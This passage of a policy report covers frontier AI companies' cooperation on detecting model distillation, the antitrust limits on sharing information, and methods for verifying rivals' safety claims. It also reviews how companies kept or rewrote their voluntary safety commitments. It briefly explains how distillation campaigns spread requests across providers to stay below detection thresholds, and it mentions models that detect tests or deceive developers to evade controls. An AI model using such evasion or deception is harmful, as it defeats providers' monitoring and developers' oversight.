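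*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, collects evidence on the scale of the practice. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

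In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The targets they listed included Grok, Claude, GPT and Gemini. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a Forum member, so the members' view of distillation is incomplete.

According to the agencies, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would detect them. Suppose that each provider investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 50,000 similar requests a day. A campaign that sends 40,000 a day to each of three providers would escape all of them, although it sends 120,000 in total. To catch it, the providers would have to find out that the three groups of accounts belong together.

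CNAS sorts the information they would need into four kinds:

- Prompts: what the customer asks for, and whether the requests look designed to produce training data.
- Identity: account details, payment methods and access credentials.
- Network: where requests come from, and whether the customer is disguising their origin.
- Behavior: how many requests arrive, whether many accounts use the same template, and how fast they switch to a new model.

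CNAS suggests that companies convert suspicious signals into hashes, which are short codes computed from the data, and compare the codes in a shared database. Two companies that received the same prompt would get the same code without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if the attacker alters one word. Methods that give similar codes for similar texts would catch more attackers, but their codes also reveal more about what the customer wrote.

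On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. According to ICLE, a law and economics research center, Bloomberg also reported that the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share. In testimony quoted by Just Security, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", also because of antitrust concerns.

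### Whether antitrust law is the obstacle

If members did hold back, legal caution is a plausible reason for this reluctance. Commercial rivalry cannot easily explain it, because the members that sell AI models all stand to gain from stopping distillation. US authorities estimate that distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in revenue each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

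But distillation also carries more antitrust risk than most safety topics. Comparing evidence of fraudulent accounts resembles sharing cybersecurity information, which the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 should not raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. Agreeing on countermeasures would go beyond sharing information. An agreement on which customers to refuse could look like a boycott, because some of those customers sell competing models. An agreement to limit new models to trusted customers for a while could look like an output restriction. Lawyers might advise against discussing such agreements but still approve an exchange of results from testing models for biological-weapons risks.

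An antitrust exemption would leave other barriers to sharing in place. The Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may disclose about their customers' messages and records, and CNAS considers it unsettled how the act's exceptions apply to this kind of sharing. Cloud companies have also made privacy promises. Amazon's cloud business guarantees that it does not share users' inputs or a model's outputs with the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see a customer who uses Claude through Amazon, even though both companies belong to the Forum.

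Some people who blame antitrust law have a stake in the argument. The Just Security article, whose writers helped develop a bill that would protect such sharing, calls antitrust fears a central factor. It cites employees of leading developers who have said so in off-the-record meetings, but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that does not want to share can easily cite its lawyers as the reason. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) makes a more modest request for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

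Some evidence also suggests that existing law allows more cooperation than companies have tried. The six members signed their agreement and exchanged information without any special antitrust protection. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

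Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Several of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce favored this route, and one stressed that the replies would have to be prompt. But according to Just Security, the process often takes months. That delay is a serious drawback for a researcher who has just found a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. It matters less for a standing arrangement, such as an annual exchange of tests, which companies could submit well in advance.

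Liability and secrecy better explain why a company would withhold information that would embarrass it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. If a developer tells competitors that its model gave useful help with a weapon, it creates a record that it knew of the danger, and an injured person's lawyer might later obtain that record. The Forum also expects companies to share less if taking part could trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

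Rivalry can also discourage cooperation. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in 2025 over competing products, although antitrust law did not require it to. Legal protection would probably help most where companies already want to cooperate, as they do against distillation. It would do much less to persuade a company to reveal a fault that could drive customers away.

### Project Glasswing and the companies left out

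Critics of Project Glasswing have the opposite worry, that AI companies and their partners cooperate too freely in the name of security. By spring 2026, Anthropic's new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public. Under the project, it gave a preview version to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike, so that they could find and fix faults in critical software. The partners were also to share sensitive information and best practices with each other.

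Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, argues that this may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Singh's concern is partly that 40 powerful companies pooling technical data in private could start to align their behavior in the market. Singh also objects that other companies are excluded. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser but makers of competing browsers cannot, which may leave them more vulnerable once the model becomes public. CrowdStrike gains a similar advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not partners either, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic chose the companies that were.

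Singh suggests that a court could treat the project as a joint refusal to deal, which can be per se illegal. That argument is weak if Anthropic chose the partners alone, because a seller may generally pick its own customers, but it would be stronger if the partners had a say in excluding their competitors. The information-exchange argument depends on what the partners discuss. They can discuss software faults without sharing prices or release plans, but "best practices" is a vague term that could cover much more.

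The security case for limiting access is that attackers can also use a model that finds faults, and defenders need time to write and install repairs. Meserole cites Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program as ways to use these capabilities for defense. Just Security adds that a wide release would have made Mythos easier to distill.

But the extra time is short. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that freely downloadable models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Restrictions can also fail. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said Moonshot had distilled Fable, a more constrained Anthropic model, despite the precautions.

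Singh notes that AI companies have raised false alarms before. OpenAI held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it had warned of did not follow the model's release. Claims about Mythos are easier to check, because software makers can confirm whether a reported fault is real. But the danger justifies a delay more clearly than any particular list of partners. Singh recommends a business review letter that could limit how long the partners have exclusive access, confine their discussions to security risks, and stop them from using Mythos to improve their own products. The Justice Department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment.

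Companies that release their models for anyone to download also risk being excluded. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear that safety scrutiny of such models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release them.

### Which facts would help rivals align

A company can check a competitor's safety claim without seeing everything. The competitively sensitive facts are often different from the ones engineers most want to hide. Copying a competitor's safeguard makes a company's product safer and leaves it with every reason to compete, but a company that learns its competitor will launch nothing before April can compete less hard until then.

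ICLE makes a similar distinction in its account of the RealPage case, which concerned software that recommended apartment rents. The sensitive data included unpublished lease prices, discounts and occupancy forecasts, but not publicly advertised rents.

The table applies this reasoning to five things that a verifier might see, starting with the least risky.

| Information | How it could help rivals align | Risk |
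|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Very little; it mainly helps the rival protect its own model | Low |
| Incident reports | Little if they cover past events; more if they mention a planned withdrawal or delay | Low to moderate |
| Test results | Little for a model already on sale; for an unreleased one, they show how capable it is and that a launch may be near | Low to high |
| Training compute | Old totals say something about costs; current or planned totals hint at the size and timing of the next model | Moderate to high |
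| Release dates | They show directly how long the rival can safely wait | High |

Timing matters as much as the type of information. Results for a model that customers can already test add little to what a competitor could learn on its own, which is one reason the 2025 exercise was relatively safe legally.

The facts that carry the most antitrust risk are also the ones that people worried about an AI race most want companies to share. If a developer knows that its competitor will not launch until April, it can spend another month on safety tests without losing customers. An antitrust enforcer may see that month as a delay customers suffer because the two companies stopped competing.

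### Checking a claim without exposing it

Suppose company B says its unreleased model refuses to answer at least 99 percent of a set of questions about biological weapons, and company A wants to check. Several methods could limit what A learns in the process.

A could assign the review to a few employees who have no role in products, pricing or research planning and who promise in writing not to discuss what they see. They would test B's model on computers their colleagues cannot access. A's lawyers would then tell management in a single sentence whether the claim held up, and the reviewers would stay away from product work for some months afterwards. But A would still employ people who know how B's model behaves, and nobody outside A could tell whether they kept their promise. Safety specialists are also scarce, so a small developer may have nobody to spare.

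With aggregation and delay, an organizer collects refusal rates from several companies and publishes only the average, some months later. This hides B's plans, but it also hides whether B told the truth. If there are few participants, the average may not conceal B's rate. Suppose three companies average 96 percent and A's rate was 98. A can work out that the other two average (3 × 96 − 98) / 2 = 95 percent. If company C has published its rate of 97 percent, B's must be 93. A has discovered that B's claim was false, but only because the average failed to hide B's rate. The method is better suited to industry-wide statistics, such as how often a certain type of jailbreak succeeds.

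With a neutral intermediary, company B gives an outside body access to its model, and that body runs the test and tells company A only whether B's claim held up. The Frontier Model Forum would be an awkward choice for this role because its members fund and govern it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

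An intermediary that collects many companies' secrets is an attractive target for hackers. It can also let competitors learn too much about one another, as the government alleged in the Agri Stats case. If it favors the companies that fund it, A is unlikely to notice, because A sees only the verdict.

Finally, A and B could run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Schnabl and colleagues proposed this approach for AI safety tests in *Attestable Audits* (2025). In outline, such a test could work as follows:

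1. A and B agree on a test program, and each computes its hash.
2. B supplies the model's weights and A supplies the questions, both in encrypted form.
3. The processor computes the hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A and B check the signature and the hash. If both are correct, each releases the key to its own data.
5. The program asks the questions and outputs only the agreed result, such as "at least 99 percent refused", with a signature that anyone can check.

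A can test B's model without seeing its weights or showing B the questions. The signed result proves that a particular program ran on particular weights, but not that the questions were good or that the model did not detect that they were a test. B could also certify one model and sell another. To rule that out, B would have to publish a hash of the certified weights and prove that the model its customers use has the same hash.

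Both companies must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. A program fixed in advance also cannot follow up a suspicious answer as a human tester would. A still learns that B has an unreleased model ready to test. If the model fails and the two companies agree to postpone their launches, the enclave gives them no legal protection.

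## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Testers can use an enclave to check how a model answers a set of questions, but not whether its developer keeps its promises. Many of the promises AI companies have made concern their own conduct, such as how they will secure a model, what they will publish and when they will stop developing or deploying a model. In 2023 and 2024 the leading developers made two sets of such promises to governments. The governments did not appoint anyone to check either set, so academics, nonprofits and reporters have done most of the checking.

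### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had sought from them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what they promised:

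1. Test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report faults.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can and can't do, including safety tests.
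7. Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments took effect immediately and were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. They had no deadlines, no penalties and no inspector. The White House called them a first step toward binding rules.

The original scope was also narrow. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, that scope did not require a company to publish a report on a new model that only matched GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most powerful model.

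### What the compliance study measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

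OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. The 16 companies averaged 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Neither the Forum nor the commitments themselves should get credit for the whole difference. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed, so the scores cannot show how much any of them changed.

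Companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92 percent, but many passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still the highest result for any commitment. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

Companies scored lowest on model-weight security. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent. The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21 percent. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a program for detecting insider threats. Companies also scored poorly on rewards for reporting faults, at 34 percent, which is surprising because a company gains little from a bounty unless people know about it.

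The commitment to share information is the closest to peer verification. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven belonged to one that demonstrably exchanged information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Nine shared information with other companies in some form. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to give the government non-public information, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

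These scores all measure what companies disclosed, which is only loosely related to what they did. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero for weight security could have had excellent security and sensibly kept quiet about it. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice well, since nobody inspected the practice itself. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

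OpenAI's 83 percent therefore doesn't mean that it kept 83 percent of its promises. A competitor could help with part of this problem. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic learned something about how well each other's safeguards worked that they couldn't have found in published documents. But the commitment with the weakest record, defending against spies, is also one of the hardest for a rival to check, because a company is unlikely to let a competitor inspect those defenses.

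Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show success, and that signatories report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. They also recommend fitting commitments to each signatory, since it made little sense to ask companies that hardly develop models to secure model weights.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second set of promises was more specific. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, so the group now included companies from Europe, the Middle East and East Asia.

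AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the agreement, lists what each company's framework had to contain. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and describe how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough.

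Outsiders could easily see whether a company had published its framework by the deadline, but checking whether the company followed it was harder. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They were to give further details to "trusted actors" such as their own governments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking compliance. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

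Four more companies joined afterwards, making 20. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped come up with the idea of such frameworks, has kept a public list of the companies that have published one. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies with a framework and xAI with a draft. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The same six were still missing from the list in December.

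The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the companies more strictly, concluding in February 2025 that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully delivered what they promised. METR lists Meta among the publishers because METR recorded only whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project also looked at what was in it.

### How complete the frameworks were

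METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that existed by December 2025. All 12 describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the framework. The other elements it compares appear in fewer frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
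| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| When to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

A framework can lack one of these elements without breaking the Seoul commitments. For example, signatories could define thresholds by estimated risk instead of by capability. But they promised to stop both development and release in the extreme case, and ten months after the deadline, only six of the 20 signatories had published conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

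The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index. Anthropic's framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Mistral, which had no framework to grade, received an F. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, hadn't published a framework either. The reviewers said the frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and they could not tell which body at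 Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' consent. They also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its internal safety group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leaders approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

These grades are informed opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long favored aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. For the others, the index relies partly on what they reported, such as Anthropic's statement that most of its framework is in operation. The findings on missing documents and altered pledges depend much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the published versions.

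### Releasing a model before its safety documents

The sixth White House commitment required a report for every significant new model but set no deadline for publishing it. If a company released a model in March and published its safety tests in June, it could still claim to have kept the commitment, even though customers would have used the model for three months without seeing the results. The Seoul commitments required companies to assess risks before release, but not to publish each assessment by then.

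According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's newer framework commits the company to publishing a specification of how each of its frontier models should behave, for example when someone tries to shut it down, and then the results of tests against that specification. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, it had found no detailed specification for Muse Spark, the Meta model it assessed. The promise as the institute quotes it has no deadline, so Meta had not clearly broken it. But without a detailed specification, a competitor testing Muse Spark would have had trouble telling whether an odd refusal was a defect or what Meta intended. OpenAI has published such a specification since May 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that serves a similar purpose.

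Anthropic's Risk Reports can also lag behind its model releases. The company promises to publish one of these broad assessments of the danger from its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows each report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If a model came out just after that cutoff, up to seven months could pass before a full Risk Report covered it, unless Anthropic issued a separate update. Anthropic says the 30 days make it easier to be thorough because its staff don't have to add last-minute developments. It also publishes system cards, which describe individual models' abilities and safety tests, but it aims for a higher standard in the Risk Reports.

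Companies also use models internally before they sell them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. Neither set of commitments included a deadline for telling outsiders about such use.

### Missing the deadline

xAI, now SpaceXAI, met the Seoul deadline only with a draft. It then set itself a deadline for the final version and missed that too, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May after The Midas Project had noticed the lapse. The version that the Future of Life Institute cites is dated August 20, 2025, six months after the summit in France.

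The finished framework commits xAI to rather little. METR quotes the framework's opening description of the thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk. A company can thus move from METR's list of absentees to its list of publishers and still be free to ignore most of what it wrote, so counting published frameworks doesn't measure how much companies have committed to.

More than a year after the deadline, Mistral had published nothing. When Axios asked about its failing grade, the company replied that the index penalizes open models. It said businesses that download its models decide how to use them and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

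That objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, since a developer can't control how other people run a model they have downloaded. It is a weaker excuse for having no framework. The central promise at Seoul was to decide in advance which models would be too dangerous to release, and developers of open models especially need such a rule because they can't recall a model once people have copied it.

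### Rewriting the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made previously mandatory tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

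OpenAI attached four conditions to loosening a requirement. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are fairly demanding on paper, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, and it would be judging a competitor whose unreleased models and internal tests it could not see.

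Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved several of the more expensive measures into the second group. One of these was security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights.

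Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research organization, which described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

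These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe even though one company had kept its promise. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

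Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They note that the old promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a catastrophe. In the second version, in 2024, it broadened the exception to any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting the many readers who thought the promise was unconditional.

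The analysts think it is better for a company to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave in place one it would not follow. A company that would have to pause on reaching a threshold also has a reason not to declare that it has reached it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and would explain in its Risk Reports why it had gone ahead with a model, including some models used only inside the company. No other developer did this in a structured way. But the analysts accept that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas admitting to high risk in a report and defending the release probably would not. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress in most cases.

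Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, was harsher in a comment published with the index, saying companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's current policy doesn't go quite that far, since it says the company would strongly consider pausing even where the policy does not require it. That commitment is very hard to break, because it only requires the company to consider a pause.

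Before the February revision, Anthropic had already loosened rules as they became relevant. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant threats did not call for this protection, because misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees.

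Each of these changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic records them in a public changelog, which makes them much easier for outsiders to find. Still, Anthropic could amend its 2023 promise whenever it became inconvenient, even if others were relying on it. All 12 of the frameworks METR compared provide for revision.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments that depend on how it compares with its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear,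 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. A model must be far more capable than ordinary commercial usefulness requires to count as "highly capable". Under one version of the threshold, it must be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

These commitments can work only if Anthropic knows what its competitors are doing. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. OpenAI's clause has the same weakness. Peer verification would be useful to both companies, because a developer that promises to be as careful as its competitors needs a way to find out how careful they are.

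Mistakes can undermine these promises even when everyone is honest. Suppose two companies each promise to keep a costly safeguard as long as the other does. Every quarter, each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has stopped and dropping its own safeguard for good. If the errors are independent, the chance that both safeguards survive two years is 0.95 to the power of 16, or about 44 percent. If better checking reduces the error rate to 1 percent, the chance rises to about 85 percent. The calculation leaves out deliberate cheating and companies misreading the evidence because they want an excuse to stop.

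A conditional promise that a company makes alone is not an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act. But the antitrust risk would grow if companies exchanged evidence about unreleased models so that each could decide whether to delay.

### Competitors as enforcers

In these cases the known public pressure came from watchdog groups, academics and reporters. A competitor has better technical knowledge than any of them, but it also has reasons to keep quiet. It may have missed deadlines or rewritten pledges itself. If its own promises are conditional, a rival's lapse also lets it relax them, which may benefit it more than complaining would.

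The exceptions in the frameworks could force a company to speak up about a rival. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had adjusted its requirements because another developer had released a dangerous system, and readers could easily guess which one. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for such a reason, it would also argue to the US government for regulating the danger. In both cases, the company would be accusing a rival while reducing its own safeguards, which is not the response the public would want.

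Companies have influenced one another's promises more clearly by imitation. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Some developers copied Anthropic's filters for questions about biological weapons. But imitation can lower standards too. Williams and Freund worried in early 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without adopting its new reports. The index published that July found weaker pledges at three other companies. However, OpenAI had introduced its clause ten months before Anthropic's revision, so the revision cannot have caused all of the weakening.

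### When a pledge becomes a legal duty

California and New York have turned some of these pledges into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A company that ignores its own framework therefore risks breaking the law as well as damaging its reputation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

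Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which the Future of Life Institute summarizes as four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

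California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These requirements go beyond what some companies had promised. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

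The duty to report is narrower than the public might expect, because three of the four reportable events involve harm that has already happened. A developer that finds before release that a model is dangerous, or learns that a safeguard has failed without hurting anyone, often doesn't have to report it. Sharing such findings still depends on voluntary channels such as the Frontier Model Forum.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. The code calls for measurable risk levels, which many of the companies' own frameworks lack, and for reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

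Companies also change what they are willing to write down when it has legal force. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets the California law and the European code, while its Preparedness Framework continues to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separating the documents makes it easier for a regulator to see which duties each company accepts. It may also leave the more ambitious promises, including most of those about when to stop, in documents that the companies will argue no regulator can enforce.

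## Nuclear power: operators who inspect one another

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants for more than 40 years, against standards that often go beyond what the law requires. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit they founded in 1979 after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, INPO grades its members, and every company with a license to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

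INPO describes its work in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Dues from INPO's 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies, and a council of outsiders advises them. About a third of the technical staff are on loan, usually for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 more people from the industry for shorter assignments in 2025.

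### How an inspection works

About every two years, each plant hosts either a full peer review or a smaller visit. Full review teams have usually had 18 to 25 experts, including people who do the same jobs at other plants. The smaller visits start with a core team of four, and INPO adds inspectors if the plant has been performing badly. INPO also runs narrower technical visits. The team typically spends a week preparing and then a week at the plant.

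Before the main visit, inspectors study the plant's data and watch its staff at a busy time, such as a refueling shutdown. During the visit, they compare the work in operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and other areas with INPO's written standards. They watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies. They also assess the plant's safety culture, including whether its leaders treat safety as the overriding priority.

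INPO then gives the plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The team presents the results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting and often adds impressions that it could not fully document. Between visits, INPO monitors the plant's data for signs of decline.

The written report is confidential. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives of the member companies meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about plant evaluations, where executives of poorly performing plants must answer for the results. INPO keeps the details of each plant's results private, so executives may not learn every score at other companies. Chief executives' attention still seems to have an effect. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said it was always clear to him what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors, but less clear at two of its coal-fired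 units.

### Why companies take the scores seriously

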